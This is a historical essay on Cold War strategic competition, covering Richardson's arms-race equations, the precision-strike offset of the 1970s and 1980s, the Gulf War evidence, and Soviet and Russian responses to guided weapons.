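The analysts also leaned towards the worst plausible case because they believed an overestimate would only waste money, while an underestimate could lead to defeat in a war. Air Force intelligence gave the highest estimates, and the Air Force would operate most of the bombers and missiles bought in response. The Army and Navy gave much lower estimates, which proved more accurate. Photographs from U-2 spy planes helped end the bomber scare by 1958, and satellite photographs ended the missile scare in 1961.

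By then the scares had affected American programmes. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), James Schlesinger, a RAND analyst who later became defence secretary, thought a "Pearl Harbor complex" had driven the United States to build bombers and ICBMs quickly to close imaginary gaps. Gresham, in a popular history, reports that the head of Strategic Air Command pressed for 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times the number eventually built. In 1967 Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, admitted that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

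McNamara's admission explains only part of the build-up. Eisenhower resisted most of the pressure for a crash programme while the missile gap was still believable. According to the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Kennedy received estimates in 1961 showing that the gap was a myth. The United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles. Fear of a Soviet lead had helped start the programme, but the programme kept its supporters in the Air Force and Congress after the evidence for that lead had gone.

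### Richardson's equations

In 1967 McNamara also gave the best-known statement of the action-reaction model. He said that a nuclear build-up by either country would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", and that this was what fuelled the arms race. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson had put the idea into mathematics between the world wars:

x′ = ay − mx + g

y′ = bx − ny + h

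Here x and y are the two countries' levels of armament, and x′ and y′ are their rates of change. The coefficients a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, and m and n measure how strongly the cost of each country's own weapons holds it back. The constants g and h stand for whatever makes each country arm regardless of the other's weapons. Richardson thought of these mainly as grievances, but they can also include domestic pressures, such as a powerful arms industry.

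The two levels stop changing when x′ and y′ are both zero, which happens at x = (ng + ah)/(mn − ab) and y = (mh + bg)/(mn − ab). If all the coefficients are positive, the race settles down only if mn is greater than ab, meaning that the restraint from cost outweighs the two countries' reactions to each other.

If two identical countries have g = h = 10, m = n = 1 and a = b = 0.5, and both start with no weapons, each adds them at a rate of 10 a year. When both have 10, the rate is 0.5 × 10 − 10 + 10, or 5 a year. At 20 each, the rate is zero and the race ends. If a and b are 1.2 instead, ab is 1.44, which is greater than 1, and the race never settles. Each country adds 14 weapons a year when both have 20, and 30 a year when both have 100.

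The equations also show how an intelligence error can enlarge an arms race. If one country in the stable case believes its rival has twice as many weapons as it really has, it behaves as if its reaction coefficient were 1 instead of 0.5. It ends up with 40 weapons instead of 20, and the rival, which has made no mistake, ends up with 30. If both countries make the same error, the race never stabilizes. Garthoff criticizes American intelligence for almost never considering that its own overestimates could increase the Soviet threat by influencing American policy. Analysts treated the threat as a fixed fact to measure.

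Finding good values for the coefficients is much harder. In the stable example, each country would settle at 10 weapons if neither reacted to the other, so reaction accounts for half of each country's 20. But two countries that ignored each other would also settle at 20 if g and h were 20. We therefore cannot tell from the size of two arsenals how much of each is a reaction to the other. To find out, we have to look at what a country does when its rival changes its arms policy.

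### Testing the model against the record

Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, told a congressional committee in 1979 that Soviet spending had shown no response to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, report that many of the former officials they interviewed cited the remark. They add that American defence spending fell by 38 per cent in real terms between 1968 and 1978, while Soviet nuclear forces expanded enormously.

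The Soviet build-up during the American pause of the late 1960s is weaker evidence against Richardson's model than it seems, because the model predicts that a country far behind will keep building even after its rival stops. In the stable example, if one side holds its arsenal at 20 and the other has only 5, the second side adds 15 weapons a year. If the first side then cuts its arsenal to 10, the second still adds 10 a year. The United States also showed less restraint than appears from the spending figures. In 1968 it was spending heavily on the war in Vietnam, and in the 1970s it added warheads by fitting missiles with MIRVs.

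The model fits less well after the Soviet ICBM force passed the American one. With the same coefficients, it predicts that a country will stop building once it matches a rival whose arsenal is not growing, but the Soviet Union kept building. Raising h to 20 would make the equations fit, since the country would then settle at 30 weapons against its rival's 20. But h stands for causes other than the rival's weapons, so raising it amounts to conceding the critics' point. A defender of the model could reply that Moscow needed extra ICBMs to make up for America's stronger bomber and submarine forces. That explains some of the excess, but hardly explains how fast it grew.

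In two 1974 articles in *Foreign Policy*, the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter made a different argument against blaming the arms race on American overreaction. He argued that Washington had tended to underestimate how fast and how far Soviet forces would grow, whereas those who blamed overreaction assumed that it habitually exaggerated the threat. The 1963 estimate supports his claim, although the missile gap does not. The errors of the 1950s may have pushed the United States into building too much, but overreaction to exaggerated threats cannot explain an arms race in years when American forecasts were too low.

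Schlesinger, by then defence secretary, wanted a better history than either side in the debate had, so he commissioned one in 1974. Ernest May, John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe set out to learn how far Moscow and Washington had imitated each other, defended themselves or acted on their own initiative. They finished the *History of the Strategic Arms Competition, 1945–1972* in March 1981. It was top secret and more than a thousand pages long. The Pentagon released a heavily cut version in 1990 and more of the text in 2002.

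They concluded that neither country had built its forces "only in direct immediate reaction" to the other. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote this against the action-reaction model, but the word "only" leaves room for some reaction. The same passage describes "complex patterns of mutual influence" and dismisses sweeping generalizations about "inexorable Soviet designs", a phrase that fits the views of some of the model's critics.

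The history has an important weakness on the Soviet side. In commentary published with Wampler (2009), the historian William Burr notes that its writers had to rely partly on American intelligence to infer Soviet intentions. They also treated American policy as a valid response to Soviet expansion and gave little weight to Stalin's security concerns. Even so, they found that early American fears depended less on what the Soviets were doing than on what they might do.

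John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull had better Soviet evidence for a 1995 Pentagon study because they could interview former Soviet officials. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote the study's conclusion that the Soviets did respond to American advances in technology. However, the number of missiles they built depended mainly on the needs of a huge defence industry for which "stability and continuity of production were imperative". Factories kept making missiles partly to avoid the disruption of stopping.

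This is the best single piece of evidence for domestic causes, but it covers only 1965 to 1985. Trachtenberg and colleagues, who defend American nuclear modernization, also begin their cases in the late 1960s. Both studies therefore leave out most of the period when the American lead was largest and the Soviet Union had most to react to. Colin Gray also criticized the action-reaction model, but he described each superpower as "almost desperately attentive" to the other in *Understanding the Arms Race* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), a reissue of his work.

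The Soviet decision to acquire a force that could retaliate against the United States was largely a response to American nuclear power. Any government in Moscow would probably have wanted one while American bombers could reach its cities from bases in Europe. Khrushchev thought a few missiles would be enough, and he abandoned that view only after his defeats over Berlin and Cuba and a rapid American build-up. Development of the SS-11, the most numerous missile of the later expansion, began in 1963, when the United States was still adding ICBMs quickly.

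Domestic causes had more influence on the timing and final size of the Soviet build-up. Technical failures delayed the first missiles, the marshals saved the mass army, and the defence industry kept production going after the Soviet Union had caught up. The American build-up before 1967 probably contributed more to Soviet parity than Brown's remark suggests, but the halt in 1967 did much less to stop the Soviet build-up than McNamara's theory implied.

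## The precision-strike offset and the evidence that it worked

When Harold Brown became defence secretary in January 1977, the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear weapons and kept its advantage on the ground. Edward Keefer, who wrote the Pentagon's authorized history of Brown's tenure, thinks the Soviets came closer to matching American strategic power in those years than in any other period. *Secretary of Defense Harold Brown* (Aftergood, 2017) also quotes his view that "by most reckonings" the Soviets were ahead in conventional forces in central Europe.

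Estimates of that lead differed widely, and governments had reasons to prefer their own. The OSD Historical Office's *NATO*, a chapter in the Pentagon's history of 1973 to 1977, reports that in 1973 the European allies calculated that NATO's ground forces had at most half the combat power of the Warsaw Pact's, and that an attack would conquer West Germany in five to seven days. James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary that summer, suspected them of exaggerating on purpose. If a conventional defence was hopeless, NATO would have to threaten to use nuclear weapons early, which most European governments preferred and which cost them less. He pointed out that NATO outspent the Pact on arms and that American pilots had more flying time. William Perry's three-to-one ratio, a count of equipment, therefore probably overstates the difference in fighting power.

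Schlesinger still thought the gap was dangerous. He wanted NATO to be able to fight for 90 days without nuclear weapons, but European governments planned to hold out for only a few days. The rise in oil prices after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 pushed Western Europe into a severe recession. NATO had set a goal of raising defence spending by 3 per cent a year, but many members now struggled even to keep their spending in line with inflation.

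The October war also showed American officers what fighting in Europe might look like, because both sides used equipment similar to NATO's and the Pact's. Gentile and colleagues report that armoured units lost up to 50 per cent of their strength. The United States had entered earlier wars expecting months to mobilize, but losses on that scale could decide a war before new divisions arrived. According to the defence scholar James Hasik, the first head of the Army's training and doctrine command concluded that on a modern battlefield "what can be seen can be hit", and then killed.

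Guided weapons threatened any army with tanks, but the Warsaw Pact had more tanks than NATO and would be the side advancing in the open. The weapons might therefore help NATO more than they hurt it.

### The research behind the offset

The Pentagon's search for such weapons began before Brown and Perry took office. In the early 1970s its high-risk research agency, now called DARPA, sponsored the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program. Albert Wohlstetter, the strategist who disputed the usual account of the arms race, chaired one of its panels. The participants assumed that a conventional weapon could replace a nuclear one in most cases if it landed close enough to its target. A War on the Rocks article dates the programme to several years before the formal offset strategy.

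Brown, a physicist, and Perry, his head of research and engineering, turned this work into weapons programmes. Perry told Congress in 1978 that the aim was for American forces to be able to see every important target on the battlefield at any time, hit any target they could see, and destroy any target they could hit.

Critics doubted that soldiers could operate and maintain such complicated equipment, or that it would work in the confusion of combat. At a U.S. Senate hearing, Perry and DARPA's director, Robert Fossum, had to answer questions about how complexity would affect manpower, readiness and the pace of modernization. The worry was reasonable, since sophisticated weapons can't make up for smaller numbers if they are often under repair.

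### Finding and striking the second wave

The Soviet plan to attack in successive waves, or echelons, gave NATO an opportunity. If the attacker has three tanks for each defending tank but sends half of them first, the defenders face odds of only 1.5 to 1, provided the other half never arrives. The American plan was to strike the later waves while they were still on the road.

The first task was to find the Warsaw Pact's moving forces. An aircraft flying behind NATO's lines would search deep into Pact territory with a radar that could pick out moving vehicles, because an object's motion slightly changes the frequency of the echo. Computers and operators on the ground would then turn the radar tracks into targets and pass them to missile batteries or aircraft. They had to work quickly, because in ten minutes a column driving at 20 kilometres an hour would be more than three kilometres from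 where the radar had detected it.

Finally, a missile would fly to the column's predicted position and release submunitions, small bombs with their own sensors that would search for individual tanks as they fell. The missile only had to get close enough for the submunitions to find targets.

All these parts had to work together. In his interview with Manea, Robert Work compares the system with Britain's air defences in 1940. The outnumbered British learned from radar and underground command posts where German bombers were heading, but their fighters had only unguided machine guns and cannon, so they still had to gather in numbers and shoot at close range. In Work's view, better information changed warfare fundamentally only when combined with guided weapons.

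Assault Breaker was DARPA's attempt to show that the whole sequence was possible. The programme began in 1978. Work says Perry assigned the project to DARPA in 1976, but Perry did not join the Pentagon until 1977. Engineers tested an airborne radar called Pave Mover, two missiles adapted from existing designs, and several kinds of submunition. In the best-known trial, at White Sands in New Mexico in late 1982, five heat-seeking submunitions each hit a different tank.

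The tanks were stationary, however, and stood in open desert. The trial showed that the submunitions could find and hit a tank once a missile had delivered them to the right place, but not how well the system would cope with jamming, decoys, smoke, German forests or an enemy who was shooting down the radar aircraft. The services never bought Assault Breaker as a single system, but its radar led to JSTARS, a converted airliner that tracks vehicles on the ground, and its missile work led to the Army's ATACMS. Even so, Soviet theorists took the idea seriously and named it the reconnaissance-strike complex.

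### Why accuracy replaces numbers

Weapons engineers measure accuracy by circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the weapons fall. If misses follow the usual bell-shaped distribution and are equally likely in every direction, the chance that one weapon lands within a distance R of the target is

P = 1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, this gives one half, as the definition requires. The chance that a single weapon misses is 2^(−(R/CEP)²), so the chance that n independent weapons all miss is 2^(−n(R/CEP)²). For a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit, that figure has to fall to 0.1, which takes

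n = 3.32 × (CEP/R)²

weapons, rounded up. The table shows the result for a target that a weapon destroys only if it lands within 10 metres.

| CEP | Chance that one weapon hits | Weapons needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.7% | 333 |
| 50 m | 2.7% | 84 |
| 20 m | 16% | 14 |
| 10 m | 50% | 4 |
| 5 m | 94% | 1 |

In the formula, the number of weapons needed falls with the square of their accuracy, so making a weapon twice as accurate cuts the number to about a quarter, and making it ten times as accurate cuts it to about a hundredth. A guided bomb that costs 60 times as much as an unguided one is still the cheaper way to hit a target if it is at least about eight times as accurate. The full saving is larger, because dropping fewer bombs also takes fewer aircraft, crews and flights over enemy defences.

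A commander can also improve the odds by increasing R, as nuclear weapons do. Air Force Magazine (2016) gives a CEP of 1.3 to 1.7 miles for the early Minuteman missile. Even at 1.3 miles, it would take roughly 145,000 missiles to have a 90 per cent chance of landing one within 10 metres of a target. A nuclear warhead made such a missile useful because it could destroy a city from a mile or more away. Precision weapons reduce the miss distance instead, which is why planners in the 1970s hoped they could take over some nuclear missions.

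The calculation assumes that every weapon works and that misses are independent. Lower reliability would raise both totals but not change the comparison much. If one weapon in five fails, the totals rise from 333 to 416 and from 4 to 5.

Errors in locating the target matter much more, because they affect every weapon aimed at the reported position. Suppose that position is wrong by 50 metres. A weapon with a CEP of 10 metres would have to miss its aim point by at least 40 metres to hit the target, and the chance of that is 1 in 65,536. The inaccurate weapon is hardly affected, since it would take about 400 of them instead of 333. An army that buys precision weapons therefore depends much more on its sensors and the network that carries their reports, and an enemy who can deceive those sensors may not need to stop the weapons.

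### Stealth and satellite navigation

Aircraft had to get through dense Soviet air defences before they could drop guided bombs. Stealth aircraft have shapes and materials that return very little of a radar's signal to its receiver. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so cutting an aircraft's reflection by a factor of 10,000 cuts the range at which a radar can detect it by a factor of ten, for example from 200 kilometres to 20.

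Brown announced stealth technology on 22 August 1980. He told reporters that existing air defences could not successfully intercept stealth aircraft, according to the transcript in Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harold Brown's “Invisible” Aircraft* also quotes him calling stealth a "new and significant offset" to Soviet numbers. The announcement came ten weeks before a presidential election, and Republicans accused the administration of giving away a secret to win votes. The F-117, the first operational stealth attack aircraft, entered service in 1983.

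The Global Positioning System (GPS) took longer. The first satellite went up in 1978, but the full constellation was not ready until the mid-1990s. A GPS receiver calculates its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. This allows what Work calls "accuracy independent of range", because a weapon guided to a set of coordinates need not become less accurate as it flies further. Until the system was complete, most precision bombs followed the reflection of a laser that someone had to keep pointed at the target, and cloud or smoke could block the beam.

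### AirLand Battle and the problem of quantity

Active Defense, the Army's doctrine of 1976, assumed that NATO could not risk losing the first battle. The West Germans opposed the alternative, a defence in depth, because it meant retreating through their country and fighting the war across the territory that NATO was supposed to protect.

AirLand Battle replaced this doctrine in 1982 and extended the fight far behind the front. As Work describes it, corps commanders would attack forces 72 hours away while division commanders dealt with those 24 hours away and battalions handled the close fight. NATO adopted a related concept, Follow-on Forces Attack, which integrated more than 100 allied programmes, according to War on the Rocks.

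These plans needed a great many weapons because, although accuracy can greatly reduce the number needed per target, there were still thousands of targets. If it takes four weapons to be reasonably sure of destroying one tank, 10,000 tanks require 40,000 weapons, and the launchers, stockpiles and radar aircraft have to survive long enough for those weapons to be used. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improving the Odds in Ground Attack*, Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Hammond, a former attack pilot, complained that even with one kill on every pass there were "not enough passes in the world to do the job". A Pentagon working-group paper on long-range smart weapons by Donohue and Gold treated the quantity NATO would need as an open question and listed affordability as a challenge.

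Brown and Perry started or rescued many of the programmes, but Ronald Reagan's administration paid for most of the weapons. Carter's government did reverse a decline in defence spending, and Keefer argues that it deserves more credit for the build-up usually associated with Reagan. Gentile and colleagues, however, report that military outlays grew by only about 6 per cent after inflation between 1977 and 1980, while the defence budget grew by more than 40 per cent between 1980 and 1986.

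### Marshall's argument about costs

Andrew Marshall wanted American technology to weaken the Soviet Union's competitive position as well as improve NATO's defences. In a 1972 RAND report, *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*, he considered how the United States should compete over decades with a rival that showed no sign of slowing down. He was writing mainly about strategic nuclear forces, and his framework was applied to precision weapons in the following years.

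Marshall started from the fact that both countries had limited resources and different strengths. He thought the United States should identify where it had a lasting advantage and move the competition there. If Soviet leaders felt obliged to keep up, they would have to devote money and scarce engineers to things their economy did badly. Gentile and colleagues quote his hope that this would "complicate Soviet problems in maintaining its competitive position". He also wanted analysts to study the Soviet military as a group of organizations whose individual habits and budgets would affect how the military responded.

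Bombers became a standard example of the approach. The Soviet Union had an enormous border to defend, and money it spent on radars, interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles could not go to tanks or ICBMs. A stealth aircraft could make much of that air-defence equipment obsolete. Perry used similar logic in 1978 when he told Congress that precision weapons could "shift the competition" to an area of long-term American advantage.

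The argument works only if the rival responds by spending money it would not otherwise have spent. That condition may not have held for the Soviet Union, where the needs of the defence industry did much to drive missile production. If the factories were going to keep working whatever Washington did, an American programme might have changed what they built without raising total spending.

It was also hard to know how much strain the Soviet economy was under. The OSD Historical Office records that Schlesinger thought the CIA had seriously underestimated the burden of Soviet defence spending and, with Marshall leading the effort, pressed the intelligence agencies to revise their estimates. Anyone trying to impose costs on a rival needs to know that burden to choose a good programme and to tell afterwards whether it worked.

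### What the Gulf War showed

A coalition led by the United States used the new weapons in January 1991 to drive Iraq's army from Kuwait. It won in six weeks, with a ground campaign of only four days. Perry, who had spent years answering critics of these weapons, wrote soon afterwards of a "revolutionary advance" in American military capability. Admiral Bill Owens, later vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought the systems and methods developed since the late 1970s had made victory inevitable and the small loss of life probable.

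However, only about 8 per cent of the bombs and missiles coalition aircraft used were guided. In 1996 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, questioned whether precision weapons had justified their cost. It also found that F-117 pilots had hit their targets with 41 to 60 per cent of their bombs, compared with the 80 per cent the Air Force had claimed.

In remarks published by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Perry replied that the GAO should have counted targets destroyed instead of bombs dropped. He was right about this. If 8 of 100 bombs are guided and each has an even chance of hitting, those 8 score four hits on average. If the other 92 have a CEP of 100 metres and must land within 10 metres of the target, they average fewer than one hit between them. Even the GAO's lower hit rate for guided bombs is remarkable by the standards of earlier wars. Guided weapons have less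 of an advantage when the target is spread over a wide area or when the bombing is meant to frighten troops into surrendering.

But the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that technology alone could not explain why the coalition won with so few losses. It lost about 240 people to enemy action out of 795,000, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in its quick victory of 1967 was more than ten times as high. If advanced equipment were the whole reason, coalition units without it should have done noticeably worse. Yet American Marines, who fought in older M60 tanks and lightly armoured vehicles, also suffered very few losses.

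Biddle attributed much of the difference to Iraqi mistakes. Iraqi crews piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in properly, which gave away their positions without stopping American shells, and outposts often failed to warn the main force that an attack was coming. He also used computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which an American cavalry regiment destroyed part of Iraq's Republican Guard. In the simulations, American losses rose sharply if the modellers either took away the Americans' thermal sights or corrected the Iraqis' mistakes. He concluded that technology and skill had multiplied each other's effects. Advanced weapons let a skilled army punish mistakes unusually severely, but they would have achieved much less against an enemy who made fewer mistakes.

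Other scholars point to the coalition's unity, leadership and supply system. A defender of the technology can answer that the bombing helped cause the weakness Biddle describes. Weeks of air attack drove many Iraqi soldiers to desert, and those who remained had good reason to stay out of their tanks, because American aircraft were using infrared sensors and laser-guided bombs to destroy the tanks one at a time. This probably explains some of the collapse, but not the poor gunnery or badly built positions, which had more to do with training before the war.

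Perry also argued that the war was a test because Iraq used much the same Soviet equipment that American engineers had designed their weapons to defeat. The equipment was similar, although the Soviet Union generally kept its best tanks and ammunition for itself. But the coalition had advantages that NATO could not have counted on in Germany. It faced no three-to-one disadvantage, had spent more than five months assembling its forces without interference, fought in open desert and controlled the air almost from the start.

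The Battle of Khafji came closest to the problem Brown and Perry had set out to solve. In the last days of January 1991, Iraqi troops crossed into Saudi Arabia and occupied the town. One of two prototype JSTARS aircraft tracked columns moving up behind them, and coalition aircraft broke these up before they could join the fight. This is good evidence that a radar aircraft could find a second wave and help stop it when the enemy had almost no means of fighting back in the air. But coalition aircraft made most of the attacks with bombs and missiles that needed a pilot overhead, and the Soviet air force and surface-to-air missiles would have contested those flights. The Army fired about 30 ATACMS during the war, and they carried ordinary unguided bomblets. Nobody used the self-guiding submunitions that had hit the five tanks at White Sands.

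## Soviet, Russian and Chinese responses to precision strike

American engineers designed precision weapons to stop the Soviet army, and Soviet officers were studying those weapons years before the United States used them against Iraq. A country whose rival gains such an advantage can copy it, counter it, or compete where it matters less. The Soviet Union worked out how to copy precision strike but could not build it. Russia relied on nuclear threats instead and acquired precision weapons much later. China built missiles that threaten the bases, ships and satellites American precision strike depends on.

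### Ogarkov and the reconnaissance-strike complex

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the Soviet General Staff in 1977, believed that nuclear weapons had become much less useful for fighting a war. In the 1950s one side might have hoped to destroy the other's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, but by the 1980s both sides had so many, on so many kinds of launcher, that enough would survive for a devastating reply. Ogarkov said in 1983 that only "suicides" would gamble on a first strike, and he dismissed limited nuclear war as a fantasy. Non-nuclear weapons were improving so fast that in 1984 he described them as almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction. In *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War*, FitzGerald (1986) concluded from such statements and other evidence that the Soviet Union had made the ability to fight without nuclear weapons a long-term goal in about 1977.

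Soviet marshals wrote partly for foreign readers, and Moscow had an interest in discouraging NATO from using nuclear weapons first. But private planning also shifted toward a longer non-nuclear phase. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, includes several interviews with General Andrian Danilevich, who worked for Ogarkov and reportedly wrote much of what Ogarkov published. Danilevich recalled that in the early 1970s the General Staff expected a European war to stay non-nuclear for hours or days. By 1977 the estimate was five or six days, and by 1981 officers thought the whole war might stay non-nuclear. He attributed this change mainly to Soviet nuclear strength, which he thought had made NATO more cautious, rather than to precision weapons.

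Ogarkov and his colleagues called the improvement in conventional weapons a military-technical revolution, comparable to the arrival of tanks and aircraft, and later of nuclear weapons. Adamsky shows in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* that Soviet officers began developing this theory in the mid-1970s, before the US Army and NATO adopted their doctrines for striking deep behind the front. The theory's central idea was the reconnaissance-strike complex, a system that would use an automated command network to connect sensors on the ground, in the air and in space to long-range precision weapons.

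A Soviet military dictionary listed the reconnaissance-strike complex as a foreign term, while American specialists thought the idea was exclusively Soviet. According to American sources that Adamsky cites, Soviet officers who studied the Assault Breaker trials gave the US military too much credit. The officers saw a revolution in what most American commanders regarded as a better way to attack the second wave of a Soviet offensive.

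### Faster attacks and more tanks

The Soviet practice of attacking in waves was partly a response to the first offset. Adamsky explains that Soviet planners in the 1960s spread their forces out in depth to make them less vulnerable to nuclear strikes. The waves would then close up at the front line, too near NATO's troops for NATO to use its battlefield nuclear weapons. Once NATO had guided weapons that could reach far behind the front, the waves waiting there became vulnerable.

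The General Staff's answer was the operational manoeuvre group, a reinforced armoured division that would break into NATO's rear early in the war instead of waiting behind the leading forces. At least two such groups would advance on separate routes and attack headquarters, nuclear weapons and the precision weapons themselves. Soviet forces introduced the idea in the exercise Zapad-81, a year before AirLand Battle became official US Army doctrine. The counter was fairly cheap because it used tanks and helicopters that the army already had. It was also risky, because a division deep in enemy territory would need fuel and ammunition brought through the area that NATO planned to bombard.

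A more expensive response was to build more tanks. Danilevich said planners expected accurate anti-tank weapons to destroy tanks five or six times as fast as in the Second World War. They put Soviet losses at about 20,000 tanks a year, against production of 10,000 to 12,000, so an initial force of 40,000 tanks would shrink by 8,000 to 10,000 a year. Factories could not easily increase production during a war, because a modern tank needed parts from 340 plants, compared with four for the T-34 of the 1940s. The General Staff therefore decided to build a large surplus in peacetime and keep older models in service as a reserve.

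A senior Soviet planner named accurate weapons as one reason for buying more than the army immediately needed, which is some of the best direct evidence of cost imposition. But he also named American industrial capacity and the memory of the German invasion in 1941. He was also referring to anti-tank weapons in general, which included cheap missiles that infantry could carry as well as the ambitious systems of the second offset.

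### Why the Soviet Union could not field the idea

Soviet forces practised with reconnaissance-strike complexes in the exercises of 1983 and 1984 but never fielded them on a large scale. Ogarkov wrote in the mid-1980s that the army did not yet have enough of the new weapons to change its structure or methods. Danilevich admitted that Soviet command systems were consistently behind American ones, which was a serious weakness because the value of a reconnaissance-strike complex depended on speed.

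The Soviet Union's deeper problem was its civilian economy. The American journalist Leslie Gelb later recalled Ogarkov telling him that American children played with computers while the Soviet defence ministry did not have one in every office. Ogarkov doubted that his country could catch up without an economic revolution, and he wondered whether it could have one without a political revolution. Soviet planners could order factories to make thousands of tanks, but they could not create a good computer industry by order. American weapons makers could draw on chip companies that kept improving their products to win civilian customers.

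Ogarkov lost his post in September 1984. Adamsky emphasizes Ogarkov's bitter quarrel with Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, over control of the General Staff, weapons purchases and the invasion of Afghanistan, which Ogarkov had opposed. FitzGerald found no evidence of a dispute over new technology, which Ustinov and other commanders also called for. These accounts are compatible because FitzGerald relied on published writings, which might reveal open opposition to new technology but would probably not reveal a private argument about what to cut to pay for it.

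By then the General Staff wanted a larger budget and more control over industry. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted the military to take up less of the economy, so Ogarkov's programme had little chance of being carried out.

### Did the offset exhaust the Soviet Union?

Admirers of the second offset sometimes argue that it helped bankrupt the Soviet Union by drawing it into a competition it could not afford. If so, Soviet military spending should have grown faster after the American programmes began in the late 1970s.

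American intelligence estimates suggest the opposite. In 1986 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) agreed that Soviet military spending had grown by nearly half between 1965 and 1975 and that a slowdown had begun in 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. *CIA Study Shows 2% Rise in Soviet Military Budget*, another press report, puts growth at 2 per cent, compared with 4–5 per cent a year in 1966–76. Over the following decade, growth of 2 per cent a year would have raised spending by 22 per cent, compared with 55 per cent at 4.5 per cent a year.

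Growth later picked up a little. The agencies estimated it at about 3 per cent for 1988, in line with the previous several years (the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says*). If American weapons caused the whole increase from 2 to 3 per cent, Soviet military spending after five years would have been 5 per cent higher than otherwise. Since the military took about 16 per cent of national output, the extra burden would have been about 0.8 per cent of output, which is a real cost but too small to ruin an economy.

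The agencies did find that the military's share of output had risen, from 12–14 per cent in the early 1970s to 15–17 per cent in the early 1980s. Military spending was growing more slowly than before, but its share rose because the economy was growing even more slowly than military spending.

All these figures are uncertain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* reports that in 1989 the Soviet defence minister put the military's share of output at 3 per cent and Gorbachev put it at 9, while the CIA and DIA stood by their much higher estimate. According to Marc Trachtenberg's *Soviet Economic Performance*, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan charged that economists had believed the Soviet economy was roughly three times its real size. If Moynihan was right and the estimates of military spending were sound, the military would have taken nearly half of all output, which is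 hard to believe.

Estimates of the trend in Soviet defence spending are more reliable than estimates of its level, because American analysts could count new Soviet weapons more easily than they could estimate their cost. They saw Moscow buying fewer new weapons than before. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, called the slowdown a temporary pause, but he was asking Congress for a large budget increase at the time. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein wrote in 1994 that the CIA's revised estimates showed Soviet defence spending roughly constant throughout the 1980s.

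CIA analysts were not sure why growth had slowed. They suggested technical trouble with the next generation of weapons, transport bottlenecks and a decision to prioritize modernizing industry. Robert Gates, the agency's deputy director, thought Soviet leaders might have considered the threat manageable.

Even with the technical trouble, the offset may have had some effect. A country that cannot build an answer to its rival's weapons will not spend much on one, but the weapons it already has still lose value. Precision strike may have hurt the Soviet Union more by making its tanks less useful than by raising its spending.

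Moscow also spent heavily on its rivalry with China. According to the CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, from the Carter years, forces along the Chinese border took a little over 10 per cent of Soviet defence spending, while ground forces and their supporting aircraft in central Europe took less than 10 per cent. The share for the Chinese border was growing faster. Danilevich recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West.

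Soviet leaders knew they were falling behind well before Gorbachev took over. The historian Mark Kramer found Politburo transcripts from as early as 1980 full of worry about the country's relative power, as Trachtenberg notes in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*. Yet in Kramer's view neither Leonid Brezhnev nor his next two successors would have considered reforms like Gorbachev's, so economic pressure alone did not determine the Soviet response.

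*The Soviet Turn Toward Conventional Force Reduction* (Gelman 1989), a RAND report, attributes the 1988 decision to cut the Soviet armed forces largely to a growing budget deficit and severe shortages of consumer goods. The cuts included the withdrawal of six tank divisions and more than 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. Many officers resisted. General Ivan Tretyak, head of the air defence forces, warned publicly that Khrushchev's troop cuts had dealt the country's defences "a terrible blow". But some commanders feared that Western technology would eventually wipe out the Soviet advantage in Europe, and they hoped that a stronger civilian economy would help them compete. The offset probably made the cuts easier for those commanders to accept, which is a much smaller effect than exhausting the Soviet economy.

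### Russia's reliance on nuclear threats

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia had no allies in Eastern Europe, a shrinking army and very little money. It faced an opponent with stronger conventional forces, as NATO had in 1953, and it responded much as Eisenhower had, by relying more on nuclear weapons. In its military doctrine of November 1993, Russia dropped Brezhnev's 1982 promise that the Soviet Union would not use nuclear weapons first.

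NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 showed Russian planners precision weapons in use again, this time much closer to Russia. In the exercise Zapad-99 that summer, Russian conventional forces failed to stop a simulated NATO attack on the Kaliningrad region, and bombers then practised nuclear strikes. Russia's military doctrine of 2000 allowed nuclear use in response to a large-scale conventional attack in situations critical to the country's security.

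Russia's nuclear threats had a credibility problem from the start because, unlike the United States under Eisenhower in 1953, Russia was threatening countries that could destroy it in return. Some Russian military writers proposed a small nuclear strike to shock an attacker into stopping, which they called de-escalation.

Western analysts disagree about whether limited nuclear use to end a conventional war ever became Russian policy. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review treated it as part of Russian strategy. Critics pointed out that Russia had narrowed its published conditions in 2010, allowing nuclear use against a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the existence of the state.

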